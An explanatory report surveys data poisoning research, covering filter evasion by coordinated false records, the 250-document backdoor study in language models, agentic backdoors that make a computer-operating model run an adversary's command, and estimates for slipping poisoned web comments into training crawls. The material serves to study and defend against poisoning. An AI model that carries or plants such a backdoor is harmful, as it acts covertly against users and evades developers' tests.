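# Data poisoning, and why an adversary might replace or withhold training data instead of subtly corrupting it

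## How an adversary can interfere with training data

Data poisoning means deliberately changing the data a machine learning system learns from, so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the adversary wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies in a later industry survey rated poisoning as potentially the most dangerous threat to their machine learning systems. Much of the research concerns small changes that a defender is unlikely to notice. An adversary also has blunter options, such as replacing the data or leaving the system with none to learn from.

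### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training data are the examples it learns from before anyone uses it. In the most familiar kind of training, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, or label, such as "cat". Input data are what the finished model processes, such as a sensor reading or a question. Someone who doctors a photograph to fool a finished model is attacking its input data, which is a different problem from poisoning.

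Training usually starts from random parameters. As Jagielski and colleagues describe the standard procedure, a program takes a random batch of examples, computes a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels, and works out the direction in which the parameters must move to lower the loss fastest (the gradient gives this direction). It then takes a small step:

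new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The program repeats this over many passes through the data. The parameters come to encode whatever patterns in the examples lower the loss, whether or not those patterns are true.

In the smallest possible case, a model has one parameter, m, which is its estimate of a quantity that an instrument has measured many times. If the loss for a reading x is (m − x)², the gradient is 2(m − x), so each reading pulls m towards itself in proportion to its distance from m. The pulls cancel when m equals the mean of the readings. A false reading therefore does more harm the further it lies from the others, but it also becomes easier to spot.

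### Who can touch the data, stage by stage

Developers collect training data for a large language model by copying a large part of the public web, so almost anyone online can contribute to it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes between placing text on the web and waiting for it to be collected, which an outsider can do, and interfering with later stages, which requires access to the developer's own pipeline. Many websites also carry third-party material through features that anyone can use, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) treats these as a route for injecting text on a large scale. That text still has to survive crawling, extraction and quality filtering before a model learns from it.

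Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of instructions and answers, a step called fine-tuning. Fewer people supply this data, but some are not employees. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points to outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points to crowdsourcing and open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet. Sometimes a contributor controls the example but not its label. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspected malware, but antivirus software labels it.

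Stored data is harder to tamper with. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, observe that an attacker who has not broken into the defender's database can only inject new records, so they regard attacks that change existing records as less realistic. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn that the threat at this stage comes from insiders and intruders. The need for access matters when comparing methods, because an intruder with permission to edit a few records can often use it to overwrite or erase all of them.

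During training, the staff, the code and the machines that run it all have access to the data. An adversary who controls the code or the model's parameters does not need to tamper with the stored data. NIST lists control of the code, the parameters and the training data as separate capabilities.

An adversary can still interfere with training data after a model is deployed. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system that uses input data from daily operation for continuous or periodic fine-tuning. NIST gives the example of detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain them as the plant's normal signals drift, so an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, and the detector will later miss a real attack.

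### Four methods and three aims

*Subtle corruption* means changes small or few enough to pass for ordinary data. *Intermittent corruption* means errors that appear only some of the time, so a single check may miss them. If each reading from an instrument has a 1 in 50 chance of being false, a technician who tests one reading will miss the problem 98% of the time, and one who tests ten will still miss it about 82% of the time.

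In *replacement*, the adversary substitutes other data for a whole dataset or a whole part of it. In *denial*, the adversary makes data unavailable by destroying them, locking them, or declining to hand them over. Only someone who holds the data can decline to hand them over, which is called *withholding*, and doing so need not involve breaking into anything.

An adversary's goal is separate from its method. The crudest goal is to make the model perform worse on all kinds of input. Researchers call this an availability attack or an indiscriminate attack. The first name can be confusing, because the attack makes the model useless while the data remain available. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in the ordinary performance figures that developers monitor.

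An adversary may also want a model to fail on chosen cases. Jagielski and colleagues measure such an attack by its target damage, the loss of accuracy on those cases, and its collateral damage, the loss of accuracy on all others. An adversary who wants to stay hidden needs high target damage and almost no collateral damage, because developers have little reason to investigate a model that still does well on average.

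The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST describes as the first of this kind, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. The adversary needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor, and later to the input data to supply the trigger. Standard tests can miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

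The methods differ in which aims they can serve. Denial cannot plant a backdoor, because a model cannot learn a trigger from missing records, but it can cause failure on chosen cases if the adversary removes only the records that cover them. Replacement can in principle serve all of these aims. However, to plant a backdoor and leave the model otherwise working normally, the adversary must prepare the replacement data carefully, which makes the method much less simple.

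### Adding, altering and deleting a share of n records

Statisticians have a compact way to describe all this. Take a dataset of n records and give the adversary a budget ε, a share between 0 and 1. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, set out three standard cases (rounding down to whole records):

- Adding: the adversary may insert nε/(1 − ε) records, so that they make up a share ε of the enlarged dataset.
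- Deleting: the adversary may remove εn records.
- Altering: the adversary may change εn records into anything at all.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that altering a record amounts to deleting it and adding another. For a given budget, altering records is therefore a stronger power than only adding or only deleting them. The share of the training data that the adversary controls is commonly called the poisoning rate.

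Subtle corruption uses a small ε. When ε reaches 1, altering becomes replacement of the whole dataset, because every record is the adversary's, and deleting becomes complete denial, because no records are left. An adversary who can only add records can never reach a poisoning rate of 100%, because the true records are still there. With n = 100, that adversary needs to add 3 records to reach about 3%, 100 to reach 50% and 9,900 to reach 99%.

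The theory of defence mostly does not cover those extremes. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) limits the corrupted fraction of the data, ε, to less than one half. If most records are genuine, a defender can hope to find what most of them have in common. Once less than half of the data is real, accurate estimation looks impossible at first glance, according to *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). Its method then offers, at best, a short list of candidate answers, one of which should be about right. If no real data is left, there is no reason for the right answer to be on the list.

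*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a defence that guarantees some answers will stay the same if an adversary inserts or deletes a limited number of training records. It sorts the records into groups by a fixed rule that depends only on each record's content, trains one model per group, and combines their answers. Each inserted or deleted record can therefore affect only one model. In the best reported case, at least half of the test images kept a guaranteed answer against more than 500 arbitrary insertions or deletions. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who replaces the whole dataset, because that affects every group.

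An adversary who can alter only a few records can still remove the information a learner needs if it is concentrated in those records. Diakonikolas and Kane construct a case in which only one value ever recurs in the data, and that value is the true mean. The recurring value may account for a small share of the records, but an adversary who changes just those records to other values removes all information about the mean.

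### A hundred readings

Suppose an instrument has produced fifty readings of 9 and fifty of 11, and the model is their mean, 10. Before computing the mean, the defender discards any reading below 7 or above 13. This is a simple form of statistical filtering, which removes training examples that look unlike the rest.

| What the adversary does | Mean without the filter | Readings that pass the filter | Mean after the filter |
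|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Changes three 9s to 1000 | 39.73 | 97 | 10.03 |
| Changes three 9s to 13 | 10.12 | 100 | 10.12 |
| Changes all hundred to 13 | 13 | 100 | 13 |
| Deletes every 11 | 9 | 50 | 9 |

The filter catches three extreme values that would ruin the mean. Three modest ones get through but barely move it, because changing a 9 to 13 raises the mean by only 4/100. To shift the mean from 10 to 12 with such changes, the adversary must alter all fifty 9s, which makes half the data false. Changing every reading to 13 raises the mean to 13, the highest value the filter permits. The filter accepts all hundred readings because each is within range, and no honest majority remains for comparison.

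Deletion also gets past the filter, in this case because every remaining reading is true. Checking readings individually can't reveal the attack, so a defender has to notice that fifty are missing. If the 9s were recorded during the day and the 11s at night, the model would now be wrong only at night. The adversary would have made it fail on chosen cases without falsifying any readings.

A checksum computed beforehand from the true readings would expose all four kinds of interference in the table. A checksum is a short code that is computed from a file and almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. The total of the readings, 1,000, can serve as a crude checksum. It becomes 1,012 when three 9s turn into 13s, and 450 when the 11s disappear, but it stays at 1,000 if one 9 and one 11 both become 10. Practical checksums use functions that make it much less likely that changes will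 cancel out. A matching checksum shows that the file is almost certainly unchanged, but not that the original readings were true.

The example understates what subtle corruption can do, because a real record may contain thousands of numbers, while a reading has only one. If each record contains 10,000 independent measurements, each typically off by 1, an honest record lies about 100 from the centre (the square root of 10,000). An adversary who controls 3% of the records can put them all at that distance in a single direction and shift the mean by 3, and a filter based on distance would not flag any of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call this the central difficulty: with many dimensions, false records can move the mean considerably even though nobody can pick them out one at a time. Better algorithms examine the records together and keep the error in proportion to the poisoning rate, however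 many measurements there are, but they also need most of the records to be honest.

### The claim, and what would decide it

The claim is that replacing or withholding training data is often simpler and more effective than subtly corrupting it. The example of the hundred readings makes this plausible, but in that example the adversary can reach all hundred. Whether the claim holds in practice depends on four questions.

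Overwriting a company's stored dataset requires much more access than posting text on a website. Knowledge of the training data also helps an adversary who wants to corrupt it, though not one who erases all of it. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves for one common statistical method that an adversary who has seen the actual training records is stronger than one who knows only what such records generally look like. Blanc and colleagues show that when the adversary adds records, a defender can cancel this advantage by gathering more data than necessary and training on a random part of it.

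The right measure of damage depends on what the adversary wanted to achieve. A backdoor may succeed completely without changing the model's average accuracy, and locking a dataset may be only a minor nuisance if the model has already finished training.

A victim is unlikely to overlook a missing dataset. The NSA advises operators that gradual changes in a system's performance more likely reflect natural drift in the data, while abrupt and dramatic changes more likely point to an attack. Operators who follow this rule of thumb are therefore more likely to miss an adversary who degrades the system gradually than one who causes a sudden change.

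To recover from denial of its training data, the victim needs a backup or another source. Recovering from subtle corruption requires finding out which records are false, or which older copy predates them, and then usually retraining the model. Adding true records to dilute the false ones can help during training but, as NSA notes, does nothing for a model that has already learned from the false ones.

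## Corrupted records in spam filters and image classifiers

Accidental errors provide a baseline for judging how much an adversary gains by choosing errors deliberately. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many wrong labels an image classifier can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies of those images with random labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. A small convolutional network, a type of model designed for images, still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

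This is possible because random labels spread evenly over the ten digits. If an image has 100 random labels and one guaranteed to be correct, the right digit gets about 11 labels and each wrong digit gets about ten. During training, the wrong labels push the parameters in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels consistently pushes them toward the right digit.

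With ten random labels per correct one, a large network still reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with far more classes, the true class was among the model's top five predictions more than 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one. Random labels reduced the accuracy of simpler models more. A perceptron, which has only one layer of parameters, fell to 40% accuracy on the digits with 100 random labels per correct one.

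The models in these experiments still learned when the errors favoured particular wrong classes, as long as the right label stayed the most common by a small margin. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples harms learning more than gaining wrong ones. So an adversary who can only make random errors would probably do better to delete data, but would have to delete a lot, because accuracy hardly changes until there are fewer correct labels than the model needs.

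Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) compared random errors with calculated ones in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned 10% of the training data for a small neural network on seven datasets, first by flipping the labels of randomly chosen records, then by also adjusting the contents of those records to do as much damage as possible. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 90% with random flips and to 88% with calculated records. On a set of spam messages, it fell from 88% to 82% and 79% respectively. On four of the seven datasets, calculated records lowered accuracy no more than random flips did, even though the calculation assumed an adversary who knew everything about the system. Flipping labels requires access only to the labels. Both methods did more harm than the 2017 results suggest, probably because the training sets held just 100 to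 300 records.

### The 2018 spam-filter experiment

A few well-placed records can do much more damage, even if the defender filters the data first. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection, a standard dataset of legitimate mail and spam. The filter was a linear model, which gave each of 5,116 words a weight and classified a message by adding up the weights of its words. The researchers added about 124 false records, equal to 3% of the training set. The defender then discarded the most unusual 5% of each class before training. Test error, the share of held-out messages the model misclassified, rose from 3% to 24%. On a collection of film reviews, the same poisoning rate raised test error from 12% to 29%.

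The researchers tried five common kinds of statistical filtering, one at a time, and the 24% is the error under whichever worked best. The filters differ in what they treat as unusual:

- The simplest computes the average record of each class and discards records that lie far from the average of their own class.
- A variant measures that distance only along the line joining the two averages, on the theory that other directions matter little for telling the classes apart.
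- A neighbour filter discards a record if even its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.
- A loss filter trains a preliminary model on all the data and discards the records that this model fits badly.
- The last uses singular value decomposition, a method that finds the few directions in which the records vary most. In emails, such a direction might correspond to a group of words that tend to occur together. The filter discards a record if too much of it lies outside these dominant directions.

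In the same experiments, these filters stopped every earlier attack that the researchers tried, none of which had taken filters into account. Koh and colleagues instead planned the false records as a group, so that each had close neighbours and passed the neighbour filter. A tight group can also pull the preliminary model or the dominant directions towards itself, which makes its members look normal when measured against them. A small group can't move a class average very far, so the records also had to stay within the distance that the first two filters allowed. Filters of this kind are good at catching independent errors, such as natural noise, but they can miss a coordinated group because they judge records one at a time.

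A 3% share of false records can cause 21 points of extra error because training minimises a loss that keeps growing the further a record lies on the wrong side of the boundary. A few extreme records can therefore outweigh many mild ones, and the model gets many true records slightly wrong in order to fit them. Directly minimising the number of mistakes would limit the extra error on the training data to about 3 points, but doing so is very hard to compute.

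The researchers assumed that this adversary could see the true training data and the test messages, and knew how the defender would train the model. When the adversary could not see the test messages, their strongest attack reached 19% error instead of 24%. When the defender trained the model differently than the adversary expected, the loss filter removed much of the damage, although the other four still failed. An adversary who could only mislabel real messages did far less harm. The experiments covered linear models, and the researchers left open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks.

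Müller and colleagues later proposed a stronger version of the loss filter. It trains a model on all the data, ranks the records by the probability the model assigns to their given labels, removes those below the steepest rise in probability, and repeats on what is left. With 10% of the data poisoned, it raised average accuracy from 89% to 94%, against 96% with clean data. The reported rates of false alarms and misses are both about 2%, but random removal scores 9% on both, which makes sense only if the rates are shares of the whole dataset. On that reading, the filter missed about a fifth of the poisoned records on average and more than half of those in the spam data. The researchers tested it only against two earlier attacks, neither designed to evade it.

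### Strong influence or ordinary appearance

Filtering relies on a trade-off that the hundred readings illustrated: extreme values are easy to spot, and modest ones have little effect. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this trade-off in image classifiers. Their method starts from a bad model, one that makes many mistakes, and computes false records that would make training settle there. Training settles where the pulls of all the records cancel, so the false records have to offset the true ones:

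average pull of true records + r × average pull of false records = 0

Here r is the number of false records divided by the number of true ones, and both pulls are those at the bad model.

In least-squares regression, which fits a line to numerical values, a record's pull grows without limit as the record moves away from the line. Even a tiny r is enough if the false records are sufficiently extreme. Logistic regression, a common classifier, is different. Measured along the direction of the model's own parameters, a false record can contribute at most about 0.28 of the pull needed to hold the bad model in place, however extreme the record is. If the true records pull the other way with average strength G, the adversary needs

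r ≥ G / 0.28

With G = 0.07, for example, the adversary needs at least one false record for every four true ones. Below the threshold, no set of false records can produce that particular model.

The threshold does not limit the damage, because a different bad model may be much easier to reach. Halving all the parameters of a logistic regression makes it less confident but does not change its answers. In one experiment on the handwritten digits, aiming for the halved model cut the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With r at 3%, the loss in accuracy rose from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points.

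Lu and colleagues also tried restricting the false records to the range of values found in the true ones, to make them look more ordinary. They then applied Sever, a filter that compares the gradients of all the records and removes the records whose gradients stand out in the dominant direction. The table shows the accuracy lost on the digits, in percentage points, with r at 3%.

| Model | Unrestricted records | Unrestricted, after Sever | Records within the ordinary range | Ordinary range, after Sever |
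|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Keeping the corrupted records within the ordinary range reduced their damage by 40% to 50%. The filter, Sever, undid more than 40% of the damage from unrestricted records but only 14% to 30% of the damage from restricted ones. Unrestricted records still did more harm after filtering, so the filter was too weak to make the restriction worthwhile for the adversary. This was true even though Sever removed as many records as the adversary had added, an advantage that a real defender would lack.

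Stronger guarantees considerably reduce accuracy. Deep Partition Aggregation, the defence that trains a separate model on each group of records, lowered the accuracy of the fully connected network from 98.04% to 94.65% before any attack. Without the defence, an attack with r at 0.8% lowered the same network's accuracy by only 2.25 points.

The adversary gains less and less from adding more records. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 lost 13.73 points with r at 3%, 16.40 at 10% and 18.33 when there were as many false records as true ones. The logistic regression lost 22.97, 63.83 and 67.01 points. In these experiments, an adversary with full knowledge of the training data could cause most of the damage with a tenth as many false records as true ones, or fewer. This counts against the claim that blunter methods are more effective, at least for an adversary who has that knowledge and can do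 the computation. Less carefully designed records did much less damage. With r at 3%, the convolutional network lost 1.11 points under an attack the same researchers published a year earlier, compared with 9.55 under the new one.

Corrupted records that look ordinary can still do damage, especially when each record contains thousands of numbers. Koh and colleagues suspect this is partly why their attacks worked well on emails and film reviews but less well on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. The classes in those image tasks were also easier to separate. Earlier work had proved that distance filters limit the possible damage on both image tasks, but found no such guarantee for the emails or reviews.

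The trade-off also depends on the false records being too few to change what counts as ordinary. In the spam data, false records at 3% barely moved the class averages. An earlier attack on the 1s and 7s, at 30%, shifted the averages enough to disable one of the distance filters and raised test error by 39 points.

### Adding records compared with replacing them

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues compared adding false records with replacing true ones. In the first version, they left the true training data intact and added 3% false records. In the second, they removed a random selection of true records before adding the false ones, so the dataset stayed the same size and about 97% of it was true. They computed the false records the same way both times.

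Replacing did slightly more damage to all three models. Logistic regression lost 23.10 points instead of 22.97, the fully connected network 6.35 instead of 6.10, and the convolutional network 9.62 instead of 9.55. The paper reports no margin of error for these figures, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

One would expect such a small gain from removing 3% of the records at random from a set of tens of thousands. The remaining 97% contain nearly the same information, and the 2017 experiments on random labels suggest that accuracy falls only when correct examples become scarce. The comparison provides very little evidence about replacing an entire dataset, because no true records would remain to offset the false ones.

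Lu and colleagues suggest that an adversary could do better by removing the most important true records instead of random ones, but that this is less likely to be feasible without direct access to the victim's infrastructure. Koh and colleagues point out that adding records may require only a new user account. On these figures, an adversary limited to a small share of the data has little reason to seek direct access unless it would allow them to remove or overwrite much more.

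### Making a model fail on a single image

The attacks described so far all aimed to lower overall accuracy, which requires large changes to the model. An adversary who wants one particular input misclassified has an easier task, and the trade-off between a record's influence and how normal it looks offers less protection. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier attack that could use 50 false records to cause an error on a single test image.

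Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied which images are easy to attack in this way. Their adversary could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (1%) by adding noise too faint for a person to see, while the labels stayed correct. The paper calls this replacing, but this report calls it subtle corruption because each altered image is nearly identical to the original. The paper also describes replacing as "notably easier" than adding and cites the appendix above, where the measured advantage was at most a quarter of a point.

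The researchers took 100 test images of planes and tried to make the model assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked in every run for 59% of the pairs of image and wrong class, but in less than 40% of runs for 17% of them.

To predict the difference, Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models labelled each test image correctly throughout training. Images that the models got right early and consistently were harder to attack. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently recognised and 94% of the time on the least. Attacks succeeded in 22% of attempts on one photograph of a car that the clean models nearly always recognised, and in 99% of attempts on another that they rarely recognised. Some attacks were easier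 because the model already made the mistake. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, a clean model gave the wrong class without any attack, and the researchers excluded those cases from a later, more detailed analysis.

The measure works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the main attack was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for a second attack. The measure often failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. When the aim was one particular wrong class, the main attack succeeded 66% of the time on images that should have been hard and 25% on images that should have been easy. The researchers suspect that the models had not learned those classes well enough for the training record to be informative. The experiments also assumed that the adversary knew the training data and the model's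 design, and the researchers note that similar attacks are much less effective without that knowledge.

An attack on one image barely affects average accuracy, so Xu and colleagues advise defenders to find the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protect those first. They suggest, for example, inspecting these inputs by hand or checking whether several models agree on them. The defender must know which inputs will matter, and this approach does not identify the poisoned records.

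The choice of target mattered more than the number of altered images. In a small test with ten hard and ten easy target images, altering 5% of the training data instead of 1% raised the success rate on hard targets only from 64% to 73%. On easy targets, the rate was still 70% when the adversary altered 0.1% of the data, or about 50 images.

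## The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

An adversary may also need very little data to hide something in a language model. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model with 600 million parameters and in one with 13 billion, even though the larger model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text.

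### Set-up and results

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting the next one. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for making the best use of computing power. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset held 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight datasets at random positions and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

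Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The paper calls this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor rather than a denial of data, because the training data stay available.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 20, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers had the models continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

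The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The rises in this table are approximate, read from charts Anthropic published with the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
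| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The shares follow from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

With 500 documents, models of all four sizes ended with a rise of roughly 355 to 460, and their curves overlapped for most of training. In the two largest models, the backdoor started to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the attack failing in runs that had only 100.

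### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

Earlier studies assumed the adversary controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents as long as the 250 used in the experiment. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because few adversaries could place so much text. But if the adversary needs only 250 documents whatever the dataset's size, a larger dataset doesn't protect the model. It may even help the adversary, because it draws on more places where someone could put those documents.

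In the earlier example of a hundred readings, the true and false readings all affected the same number, so adding true readings would have reduced the effect of the false ones. A rare trigger phrase, by contrast, doesn't appear in clean documents, so they give the model no competing examples of what should follow it. Training on clean documents can weaken the association only indirectly, by changing parameters that the model uses for many purposes, including this one. The researchers note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

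Rarity also hides the backdoor from ordinary tests. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a study of models that classify chemical compounds, proves a simple bound for an idealised backdoor that changes the model's answer only when the trigger is present:

error with backdoor ≤ error without it + share of clean inputs that contain the trigger and have a different right answer

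If one clean input in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor adds at most one error per million, however reliably it works.

The researchers tested more directly whether the percentage of poisoned data matters, using Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work.

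The pattern also held in fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune online, the language switch worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a curve in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The curve implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more of them to reach the same 80% success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the results about as well.

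### The number in later experiments

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one behaviour and one training method. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor affected how the model used software tools. It counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. These runs support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

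*PoisonForge* (2026) used 10 poisoned examples, 1% of a fine-tuning set, to change how models answered on chosen tasks. Across twelve models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. Under the most favourable settings, its success rate exceeded 70% on eleven of them. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable than smaller ones. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard tests.

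The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, raising the learning rate (the step size) cut that number from 90 to 20. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poisoning during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, depends on both the model's size and how far its training has progressed. So "nearly constant" is best read as a statement about adding clean data within a given set-up, and an adversary could not rely on the same number for a different model or behaviour.

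### Whether later training removes the backdoor

The researchers kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, though they found no clear rule. In a related test, the attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took much more training than the last.

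Freshly poisoned models sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. After a little clean training, they mostly stopped doing so, while their response to the real trigger declined much more slowly. This helps the adversary, because a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Training against the planted behaviour worked far better. The researchers fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that developers give a model before release. A hundred such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. But these examples trained the models to do the opposite of what the poison had trained them to do. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does has to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

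The study did not put its gibberish backdoor through realistic training of that kind. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did this with a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model that operates a computer run a command chosen by the adversary. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave each model several stages of clean training. They tested each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the model issued the command at least once.

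By that generous measure, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model when the trigger was ordinary text that might occur naturally on the victim's computer. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Some attacks still succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. However, this occasional success is much weaker than the reliable effect in the gibberish experiment.

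*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite trend with model size. Its poisoned text made models favour one company over a competitor without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A preference that shows up in ordinary answers may be easier to train away than a response to a trigger, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle that. It remains uncertain how well backdoors survive in the much larger models that companies now sell.

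### Getting 250 documents into the dataset

In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that an adversary's main difficulty is getting any page of their own past the developer's data selection, not the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would enter the training data could simply make that page longer.

*Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds for comments on public web pages. Its researchers simulated the process on stored copies of pages, so they did not post anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Extraction of the text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the later filters for language and quality:

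0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million. It describes this as feasible with automated posting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments. On suitable pages, about 4% of the comments survived.

However, the comments averaged under 40 words, while each of the 250 documents in the experiment held more than a thousand, so the experiment does not show that 250 surviving comments would be enough. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting may therefore stop the attack used in the 250-document experiment but still let through misinformation written in ordinary prose.

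### False medical statements without a trigger

Alber, Yang and colleagues studied that kind of poison in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service. A press report, *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, says the researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens. Although they call this replacement, the change is small enough to count as subtle corruption.

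The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the public tests commonly used for medical language models. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told his hospital, NYU Langone, that such models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified training data.

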